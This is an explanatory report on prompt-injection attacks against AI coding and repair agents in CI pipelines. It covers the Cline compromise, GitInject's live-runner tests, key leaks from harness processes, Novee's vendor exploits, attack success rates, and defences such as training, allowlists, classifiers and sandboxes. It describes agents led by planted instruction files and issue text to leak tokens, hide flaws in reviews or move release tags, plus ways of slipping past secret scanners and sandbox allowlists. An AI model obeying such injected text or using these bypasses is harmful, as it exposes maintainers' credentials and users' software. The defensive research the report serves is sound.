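The unauthorised release of Cline is a fact, and the cache was probably poisoned. A prompt injection in an issue title is a plausible first step, but there is no direct proof of it. Several of Cline's nightly builds failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. Khan thinks someone did poison the cache and calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but he doesn't claim to know. Neither he nor Rizwan identifies an issue that carried the instruction.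 SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the route only as reported.

Cline had told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but someone with the token could bypass Cline's workflow and publish directly to npm. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now publishes only through GitHub Actions, which attaches a signed record linking each version to its source code. Plate advises users to be suspicious when a package that normally has such a record suddenly lacks one.

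### The model's mistake and the maintainers' choices

Claude made the mistake of following an instruction in an issue's title to install a package. With a different workflow, Cline would have lost an API key at most. The maintainers had given shell access to a job that mainly needed to read issues and reply, and had let strangers start it. Their release job used a cache that less trusted jobs could write to, and anyone holding its nightly tokens could publish to every user. Rizwan accepts much of this, writing that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

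Most of these weaknesses are older than coding agents. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow that involved no model, where an outsider could run code by giving a branch a malicious name. The workflow had a read-only token and no secrets, but an attacker could still reach the project's releases through the shared cache. StepSecurity reports that in early 2026 an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw stole a token from the awesome-go project by submitting a pull request with altered code, which a `pull_request_target` workflow ran directly.

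A conventional script that labels new issues doesn't run commands it finds in their titles, so a project could safely let anyone trigger it by opening an issue. If the maintainers replace the script with an agent that has a shell and leave the other settings unchanged, anyone who opens an issue may be able to run code in the pipeline.

### GitInject: attacks on live pipelines

Most prompt injection tests simulate the agent's tools by returning a prepared answer when the model requests a command. Isbarov and colleagues argue that these simulations omit factors that decide the outcome in CI, such as where GitHub stores a token and which network addresses the runner can reach. GitInject instead creates a real GitHub repository for each run, installs a real workflow, submits the attack, checks the result and deletes the repository.

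To compare simulators with real build runners, researchers tried 69 combinations of attack, model and task on live runners and in three existing simulators. Fourteen worked on the live runners. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, missed 10 of those 14 and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed live. The other two simulators missed all 14. One reason for the misses is that GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository, checkout, saves the job's token in a configuration file. A command that reads this file returns a working token on a real runner but nothing in a simulator. The three simulators weren't designed for continuous integration, so these results are weak evidence of how well they work elsewhere.

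The main experiment tested eleven attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. At least one serious attack worked against each provider. The table separates text in an issue or pull request from instruction files, and leaves out an attack that only wastes money.

| Model | Successful attacks through issue or pull request text | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
| --- | --- | --- |
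| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and on GitHub all five runs of each attack had the same result. But five runs is a small sample, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. Ten rewordings of two of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same results as the originals, which suggests the exact wording wasn't decisive.

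### An instruction file from the branch under review

Instruction files worked so much better because of when and how the harness reads them. To review a pull request, the runner first checks out the project with the proposed changes included. If the attacker has added a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the harness presents it to the model as the project's own guidance. An outsider can therefore give the reviewing model instructions before any maintainer has accepted the change.

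In one test, a pull request included a module that protects web forms against forged submissions. The module compared secret values in a way that can leak them through small timing differences. A CLAUDE.md file in the same pull request contained an instruction for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to a separate security team. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but raised only unrelated points when it was present.

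This attack runs no code during the review, but it could help a malicious patch get merged and run later. In the other type of instruction-file attack, the agent ran the attacker's command on the runner to collect a token, then posted the result in its review.

Calling this a failure of the model would be a little unfair, because the harness had presented the file as coming from the project's owners, which is true in most projects. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, so a better model can help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini tested, complied with both. Two attacks are too few to show a trend.

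The weakness extends beyond GitHub. Two of the Claude attacks also worked through CLAUDE.md in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face. Token theft also worked from the pull request's description on Hugging Face, but not on GitHub or GitLab.

Isbarov and colleagues changed the Gemini workflow's trigger to `pull_request_target`, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the Gemini key from a stranger's pull request. An attacker can't steal the key this way from a project that uses the ordinary trigger.

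### A failing test that moved a release tag

GitInject also includes an attack on a repair agent in the strict sense. When a build fails, the workflow downloads the logs and passes them to Claude, which fixes the code. In the attack, a pull request added a failing test whose error message listed deployment steps. The setup included a predefined command for Claude to carry out any deployment steps mentioned in the logs.

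The researchers ran this five times from the repository owner's account, and it worked every time. Claude wrote the missing code, then moved the label for version 1.0.0 to the new, unreviewed commit. Anyone who fetched version 1.0.0 by that label would have received the changed code. The result supports Fu and colleagues' expectation that CI output can carry instructions just as a service's error responses can, though in this setup Claude had practically been asked to follow instructions in the log.

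The attack failed every time it came from an outsider's fork because the workflow never started. The workflow ran only if its triggering event listed a pull request, and GitHub leaves that list empty for forks, so the model played no part in stopping the attack. A maintainer who changed this condition to let the agent also repair outsiders' builds might remove the protection without noticing. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the attack from their results because it requires someone who can already push to the repository.

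### Small changes to the workflow file

Isbarov and colleagues tested how well maintainers could defend against the nine pull-request attacks by changing the workflow. They also ran five harmless review tasks to see how much each change interfered with normal reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 9 |
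| Don't save the job's token to disk at checkout | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 |
| All three of the above | 4 | 2 |
| Run the agent only for listed authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four of the above | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

Not saving the token is a one-line change that had no downside in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it to every project, with or without an agent. The author list works by denying strangers the service, and it stopped all nine attacks only because they all came from strangers.

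The result in the last row is less serious than it looks, because the agent had no permission to merge and a person would have to accept its patch before any malicious code in it could run. Every attack met its original goal because the agent still gave misleading reviews and leaked tokens.

Removing Markdown files worked well here but may not keep working. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Claude Code's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these and expect vendors to keep adding more. One of the two attacks that still worked after the first three changes only increased the owner's bill, at an estimated $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7.

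### Keys left in the harness's own process

Vendors have tried to let agents run commands in CI without exposing keys to those commands. The harness needs a key to call the model, but the commands it starts usually don't, so it can remove the key from their environment variables. On Linux, however, a program can often read the environment variables of another process running under the same account, so a command may still be able to read the key from the harness unless something blocks that access.

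Several researchers found this gap in different products. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that GitHub's Copilot agent removed keys from its shell commands but left them readable in the parent process. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that an issue with a hidden comment exposed four credentials after a user assigned it to Copilot. The encoded keys also got past GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. GitHub first called this a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid a $500 bounty.

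GitInject recovered the Gemini key from Gemini CLI's parent process. The injected instruction worked in all five runs when it came from a GEMINI.md file, but it never worked from a pull request's description with any of three Gemini models. The harness had the same gap in both cases, and only the model's refusal protected the key when the instruction came from the description.

Microsoft reported a variant in Claude Code in June 2026. Claude Code could run shell commands in a sandbox with the keys removed, and did so automatically when strangers could trigger the agent. But the Read tool, which opens files, ran in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox. An injected instruction could make the agent use this tool to open the system file that lists the process's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. In its test, Microsoft disguised the instruction as a compliance review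 and requested the key in an altered form, so neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner stopped the leak.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to several such files. The attack started no new process, so it was not code execution. A project that carefully restricted Claude's shell commands but let it use the Read tool would still have been exposed.

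This test took place in a lab, but Microsoft had begun the research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one, an issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features gave the agent exact steps for adding hidden code to a documentation page, and the agent made the change. If a maintainer had merged it, the code would have run in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the person who filed the issue was using it to find out which attacks work.

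Microsoft advises maintainers never to let one workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It also recommends the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows as a model for isolating untrusted text. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported a flaw in that product: a stranger could open an issue in an organisation's public repository and make the agent retrieve data from its private ones. So a workflow without any publishing keys may still have access to secrets, such as private source code.

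### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on all three large vendors' agents at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". He blames the way harnesses combine decisions that are reasonable on their own. A secret can leak when one check approves a command because it looks safe and another part of the workflow publishes the output by default.

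An issue in Anthropic's repository led to code execution on the runner and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Underhill reports that Anthropic patched this several times and assigned it CVE-2026-54316. Meged found a new way through after each patch, partly because he could see from the patch where the new boundary lay. One later method hid stolen data in requests to a Hugging Face repository, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Meged says the fixes weren't careless and that each closed the hole he had reported. He is more critical of paying a bounty for each finding, because it lets a vendor treat a problem as solved when the underlying exposure remains.

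For Gemini CLI, Meged used the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. The harness failed to enforce one of the restrictions when it ran the command, and the attack then read credentials from the parent process. Google's advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, has the maximum severity score of 10. Google responded by changing which files and settings Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present, even though this broke some existing workflows.

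The Codex attack described earlier, which relied on a writable AGENTS.md, targeted a workflow that looks for duplicate issues and runs an agent twice in the same folder. Codex's default sandbox protects a list of paths, but the second run still loaded the file that the first had left.

GMO Flatt Security found that an attacker without write access could start the agent in one mode of Claude Code's action, because that mode didn't verify that the account behind a trigger belonged to a person. The firm used Anthropic's own issue workflow as its example. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.94 of the action, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. RyotaK, who found the flaw, says he has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

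A stolen credential can also give an attacker access well beyond the repository. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue for Google's Gemini action. The attack combined a leaked credentials file with a faulty list of permitted tools, and gave the attacker permission to edit an entire Google Cloud project.

Vendors can fix their harnesses, but each project controls its own workflow files. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked. If a project updates its agent but still lets strangers trigger a job that has a shell and a publishing key, it remains exposed to the next bypass.

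## How often do agents run injected commands, and do checks before execution stop them?

In tests from 2025, coding agents ran injected commands in 41% to 84% of attempts when nobody had to approve each command. AI companies report rates below 1% for some of their 2026 models. The models have probably improved a lot, but the two sets of tests also measured different things. Even when the rate per attempt is low, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. The damage also depends on what other checks a command must pass before it runs.

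### Cursor and Copilot in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub's Copilot with 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Most payloads simply described an action, such as listing the machine's environment variables or creating a user account, and the agent had to work out the command. The search for cloud credentials described earlier was one of these tests. The researchers planted each description in an instruction file and asked the agent to refactor a project by following it. Both editors had permission to run any command without asking.

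On one TypeScript project, the attack success rate was 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4% for Cursor with automatic model selection. The editor also affected the rate, since Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69.1% of tests in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot. Across five projects in different languages, Cursor's rate was between 66.9% and 84.1%.

These rates somewhat overstate how often attacks worked, because an attack counted as successful once the agent issued a matching command, even if the command failed or did only part of the job. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole action, which would lower the top rate to about 75%. The main results also describe one effective template rather than injected text in general. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, between 0 and 19 worked, depending on how the planted text presented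 the command.

An attack could fail without the agent resisting it. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests. Liu and colleagues couldn't record the agents' reasoning, so it's unclear whether the agent had detected the attack or had just not acted on that part of the file.

### How the developer's request changes the outcome

Rewording the developer's request made little difference in the same study. With each of five versions, including one that only asked the agent to rewrite the README, the attack succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20.

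Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, examined the developer's side in more detail. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 1,920 times on 20 real repositories, varying the task, the style of the request and the agent's standing guidance. The attack was malicious code in a build or test file, with no injected instruction. It counted as successful only if a secret from the machine reached a stand-in for the attacker's server, a stricter test than counting executed commands.

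| Task given to the agent | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous request, since the payload was in a file that the tests load. Agents also seemed less suspicious of test files, warning the user in only 8.2% of test runs, compared with 30.9% of installations. Even when an agent had read the poisoned test file, the attack succeeded about half the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents inspect build files when setting up a project but treat test files as tools to use when running tests.

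Bug fixing, the core task of a repair agent, had the lowest rate, but an agent fixing one bug may run only a few tests and never load the poisoned one. The rate might rise towards 45.5% if a developer also asks the agent to get the whole suite passing, though the study didn't test this.

The style of the request had a much smaller effect. The researchers rewrote each task in three styles based on real prompts from social media: chatty and vague, very short, and careless with typos. Only the very short requests had a clear effect, lowering the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with a margin of error from 2% to 49%.

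*Beyond the Payload* gives two conflicting explanations for this. Either a short request made the agent explore more, so it found the malicious code, or the agent did less and never reached the code. The second fits the evidence better. Agents read the poisoned file about as often as before, and in one matched pair of runs the short request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, compared with 52 and six for the normal request. Keeping requests short is therefore a weak defence, because the agent is safer only to the extent that it leaves work undone.

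### What AI companies report for their 2026 models

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 16.5% chance against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

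For coding tasks specifically, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

Coding may be one of the safer settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. The newer Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 on coding, more likely because Anthropic made the test harder in between than because the model was easier to attack.

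OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23%, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The test isn't specific to coding. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra might do worse against attackers that work differently.

### Why these rates can't be ranked together

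These figures range from 0.2% to 84%, mostly because the tests differed. The attackers had different numbers of attempts, only some could adapt, and the researchers defined success differently.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how a study defines success. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents that operate a desktop computer harmless requests in situations where carrying them out could do damage. They ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run caused harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 73.0%. If every run carried the same independent risk, a risk of about 35% per run would produce that figure. Their definition was strict in another respect, since an agent that visited a phishing site but gave away no information counted as safe.

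| Source | Rate | Attack | Attempts | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 41–84% | Fixed text in an instruction file | 1 | A matching command, even if incomplete |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9–46% | Fixed malicious code in the project | 1 | A secret reaches the attacker |
| Ding and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | Hazards in the task or on the screen | 3 | Harm in at least one run |
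| Schneier, Opus 5 | 2.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | At least one success |
| Digital Applied, Fable 5 | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | The attack succeeds |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Automated attacks on agents in general | Average per query | The model fails to resist |

Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. For example, on the same benchmark, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

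### How a low rate grows with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed.

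| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, most likely because some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 47% of the time on ten targets and never on another ninety. The average success rate per attempt is still 4.7%, but a hundred attempts on each target would break only the ten weak ones. The formula also overestimates the rate for Opus 5, though by less. It gives 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

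Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker keeps sending the same text. In the GitInject tests on GitHub, identical text gave the same result every time, so trying again probably wouldn't have helped. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and a maintainer who blocks the attacker after the first strange issue can stop the remaining attempts.

A success rate per attempt is of little use for judging the risk from a determined attacker unless the number of attempts is also known. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts at each scenario would break 56% of the scenarios. If the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios, the share broken could be close to 0.41%.

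### The information each check has

Developers and vendors use five main checks to stop an injected command before it runs. Each has different information to work from.

| Check | Information available | What remains to be inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model | Everything in the model's input | Who wrote each part, and whether the developer would want the agent to act on it |
| Security guidance in the prompt | The same input, plus written rules | Whether a rule applies to the current step |
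| List of allowed or forbidden commands | The text of the command | What the command will do, which the list's author had to guess in advance |
| Human approval | The command and the agent's explanation | What the command will start, and whether the explanation is true |
| Classifier that approves low-risk commands | The command and whatever context the product supplies | Whether the command is safe in this project |

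Filters can also check an issue before the agent reads it or a patch after the agent writes it, but they missed many of the malicious bug reports described earlier.

### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

AI companies train their models on simulated attacks so that the models continue with the user's task. In OpenAI's version, GPT-Red keeps producing attacks, and Astra learns to resist them while still doing legitimate work.

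Of the five checks, training covers the most because it affects every step the agent takes. It can stop the agent from writing a malicious module or changing a configuration file, as well as from running a command. It adds no delay and requires no action from the developer. Training probably accounts for much of the improvement reported in the system cards.

A model that has learned to ignore injected instructions may still run malicious code that comes without any. The poisoned files in the study by Zhu and colleagues contained only code, so the model had to recognise that the code was malicious to resist the attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

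Longer repairs may also be riskier. Ding and colleagues found that safety training affected desktop agents mainly in the first few steps of a task and rarely later. If coding agents behave the same way, they would be more likely to follow an instruction in the output of the tenth test run than one in the original issue.

### Security guidance in the prompt

A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can add security rules to the agent's standing instructions. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated such rules automatically from known attacks and recorded failures. They put the full rules into the prompt at the start of every session, because if the model had to decide when to load them, a malicious request could persuade it not to.

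They tested the rules on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents.

| Defence | Harmful requests the agent carried out |
| --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% |
| One set of rules for all types of attack | 43.6% |
| A separate set for each group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| A separate set for each type of attack | 14.5% |

All the rule sets had the same length limit, so rules for a single type of attack could be much more detailed. The 14.5% is hard to achieve in practice because the operator would have to know which type of attack to expect. A repair agent that reads public issues could face any type, so 43.6% is the more relevant figure. The rules did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate filtering model (42.7%), without the need to run a second model.

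The rules caused few unnecessary refusals. On 731 ordinary programming tasks, agents refused an average of 0.14% on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents completed the other tasks as well as they did without the rules. They tested requests that were harmful in themselves, rather than instructions hidden in a project's files, so their figures may not apply to indirect injection.

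Results from poisoned projects are less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues gave Codex rules against running unverified code or contacting the network without confirmation. The agent warned the user more often, but the attack success rate didn't clearly fall. Warnings often came after the payload had run. The researchers recommend that the harness stop the agent as soon as it raises an alert. This would prevent the agent from continuing after a timely warning, but it wouldn't help if the payload had already run.

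### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Checking against a list always gives the same result for the same command, and injected text cannot change that result. The check's usefulness depends on how much the attacker's commands differ from those the agent needs.

The manipulated agents in *Your AI, My Shell* created user accounts and changed system services, which repairing a program seldom requires. A project could forbid those commands with almost no effect on repairs. But the agents also used ordinary commands for finding and displaying files, which a repair needs constantly. In Cursor, attacks that gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, while attacks that sent data away succeeded 55.6% of the time. A list that permits reading files but forbids network commands would probably stop many attempts to send data out but few attempts to locate it.

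Code that the agent writes to a file gets around a list, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the agent saved the attacker's command in the project's source code in 277 of 314 further runs (88.2%). This figure counts files written rather than commands run.

### Human approval

Unlike the automatic checks, the developer knows what the task was. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, Cursor was about to change the machine's login settings during a simple refactoring job. The agent warned that the operation was sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but the tests ran with automatic approval, so nobody did. A developer who read that message would have had good reason to refuse.

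Developers may find it hard to read every approval request carefully. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the agent made 52 tool calls while working on a single issue. If a third of those calls had needed approval, the developer would have had to answer about 17 requests, nearly all of them harmless. The AI Now Institute points to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic's documentation uses the term "prompt fatigue" for the effect of repeated requests. The concern is reasonable, but the research on automation bias comes from other fields, such as medicine, and none of the studies here measured how often developers approve an injected command.

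Approval also has to come before the command runs. Liu and colleagues cite flaws in Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099) and Copilot (CVE-2025-62222) that could let an attacker's command run before the tool asked whether the developer trusted the project. The vendors have acknowledged both flaws.

### Automatic approval and Friendly Fire

Some products use a classifier to reduce how often developers are asked to approve commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model assesses each proposed command, lets it run if it seems safe and asks the developer about the rest. Codex's auto-review similarly approves or rejects requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a command that needs more access than the sandbox allows. Anthropic and OpenAI present these modes as safer than letting the agent run everything.

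Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute exploit mentioned earlier, worked against both modes. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published it in July 2026. They added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, along with files that made the program look like part of the project's own security checks. Then they asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent concluded that it needed the program for the review and ran it on the machine without asking for approval.

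| Tool | Versions | Models | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Remote code execution |
| Codex, auto-review | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Remote code execution |

Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. They repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. The exploit fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting vulnerabilities, but the researchers contacted both companies and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither their report nor the article in Infosecurity Magazine mentions a reply.

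In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. A more capable model may be better at spotting such discrepancies, but that helps only if the model or the harness then refuses to run the program.

The AI Now Institute concludes that better models can't fix this weakness. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive system. That advice would rule out most repair-agent work on public issues and third-party code. Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, agrees that the weakness is architectural but disputes the broader conclusion. He blames a common setup in which one process combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive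 environment, with only a classifier as a guardrail. The experiment better supports his narrower point. It shows that a classifier shouldn't be the only barrier, but it gives no success rate, so it can't show how often the classifier fails.

### What imperfect checks are still worth

Checks that sometimes fail can still prevent most attacks. The AI Now Institute mentions a real case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction for coding agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. An attacker therefore has to work harder than that to get past Claude Code.

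Several checks together should do better than one. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that Opus 5's training, detectors for injected text and Claude Code's auto mode together reduce the attack success rate to "~0". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Friendly Fire got past auto mode with earlier models, but the reasoning is sound. If a model follows the injected text in 2% of attacks, a classifier misses 10% of the resulting commands, and the two fail independently, only 0.2% of attacks get through.

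The agent and the approval step may not fail independently. In Friendly Fire, the same misleading files led the agent to run the program and failed to trigger the approval step. A second check adds the most when it uses different information. For example, a list of forbidden network commands doesn't depend on how convincing the project's documentation is.

Lower success rates also mean an attacker needs more attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of two to succeed when half of them work, and 500 when 0.2% do. On a public project, hundreds of malicious issues would be hard to miss, and even one failed attempt can leave a refused command in a log or a warning on the developer's screen. A maintainer who sees that evidence can block the account and look for other attempts.

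Rehearsing an attack beforehand, which TrojanForge automates, reduces both benefits because the attacker's failed attempts never appear in the victim's logs. Commercial models usually run on the vendor's servers, so the failures may appear in the vendor's logs, but the vendor would have to recognise a rehearsal among a great deal of ordinary use.

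## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox limits what a running payload can reach, even if the agent never noticed the attack and the command looked harmless. Anthropic says this distinguishes Claude Code's sandbox from its approval rules, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, whatever the model chose to run. But a repair agent must be able to change the project's files, so the payload usually can too, and several of the known escapes began with such a change.

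### Four ways to confine a process

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles these requests.

With process-level restriction, the command runs on the developer's normal system and can use the tools installed there, but the kernel blocks some of its requests. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap to hide files and network connections from the command. The same limits apply to any process the command starts.

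A container gives the command its own set of files and its own view of running processes and the network. Developers usually mount the project's folder, which makes it appear inside the container. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the payload escape. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel to intercept and handle the container's system calls. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete operating system on simulated hardware.

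| Method | What the payload can see | What must be free of bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process-level restriction | The real machine, except what the rules forbid | The host's kernel and the rules |
| Container | The container's own files and any mounted folders | The host's kernel and the software that sets up the container |
| System-call interception | The same as in a container | The intercepting kernel, which exposes only a small part of the host's kernel |
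| Virtual machine | A separate computer and any shared folders | The hypervisor, which is the program that runs the virtual machine, and its simulated devices |

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for that agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises running agent-generated code in isolated environments such as virtual machines.

A stronger barrier helps against an attacker who knows of a kernel flaw, but attackers can often escape without using such a flaw. Positive Security escaped Auto-GPT's container through a misconfiguration, and the researchers who escaped the sandboxes of Cursor and other agents in 2026 exploited badly written rules or software outside the sandbox. For most projects, what the sandbox shares with the host probably matters more than which of the four methods it uses.

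### Why repairs need the network

A payload without a network connection can't send anything to the attacker or download more code. Anthropic argues that file and network limits each fail without the other. An agent with open network access could send out any SSH keys it can read, and one with open file access could change the system to gain network access.

But repairs often need the network. In the invoice project, the agent had to install a date library. Other bugs appear only when the program talks to a database or another team's service, as in the failing integration test that Fu and colleagues used. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy, the program that relays all permitted traffic. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't connect directly to a test server on the developer's own machine. Anthropic suggests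 running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have the developer's full access. It warns that if the exception covers a script in the project's folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

The usual compromise is a list of permitted sites. Docker's sandboxes for agents block all outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it, but Docker's "balanced" preset already permits package managers. According to GitHub, the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent permits package registries for more than ten programming languages by default. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request, which gives reviewers a useful sign of an attack.

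Cursor's *Run Modes* lists nearly a hundred sites and groups of sites that sandboxed commands can reach by default. Many of them, including GitHub, let anyone with an account upload data, so a payload that includes the attacker's account details can send stolen data there. Novee's researchers did something similar when they hid stolen data in requests to a Hugging Face repository.

A list of allowed sites also depends on the proxy correctly identifying where each connection goes. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out.

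Codex's cloud version separates installation from repair. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase installs the listed dependencies with network access and any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. A payload that first runs during the repair therefore has no access to the secrets or, by default, the network, but a poisoned package can use both if it runs its code during installation. The design also works less well when the agent needs another library halfway through a repair.

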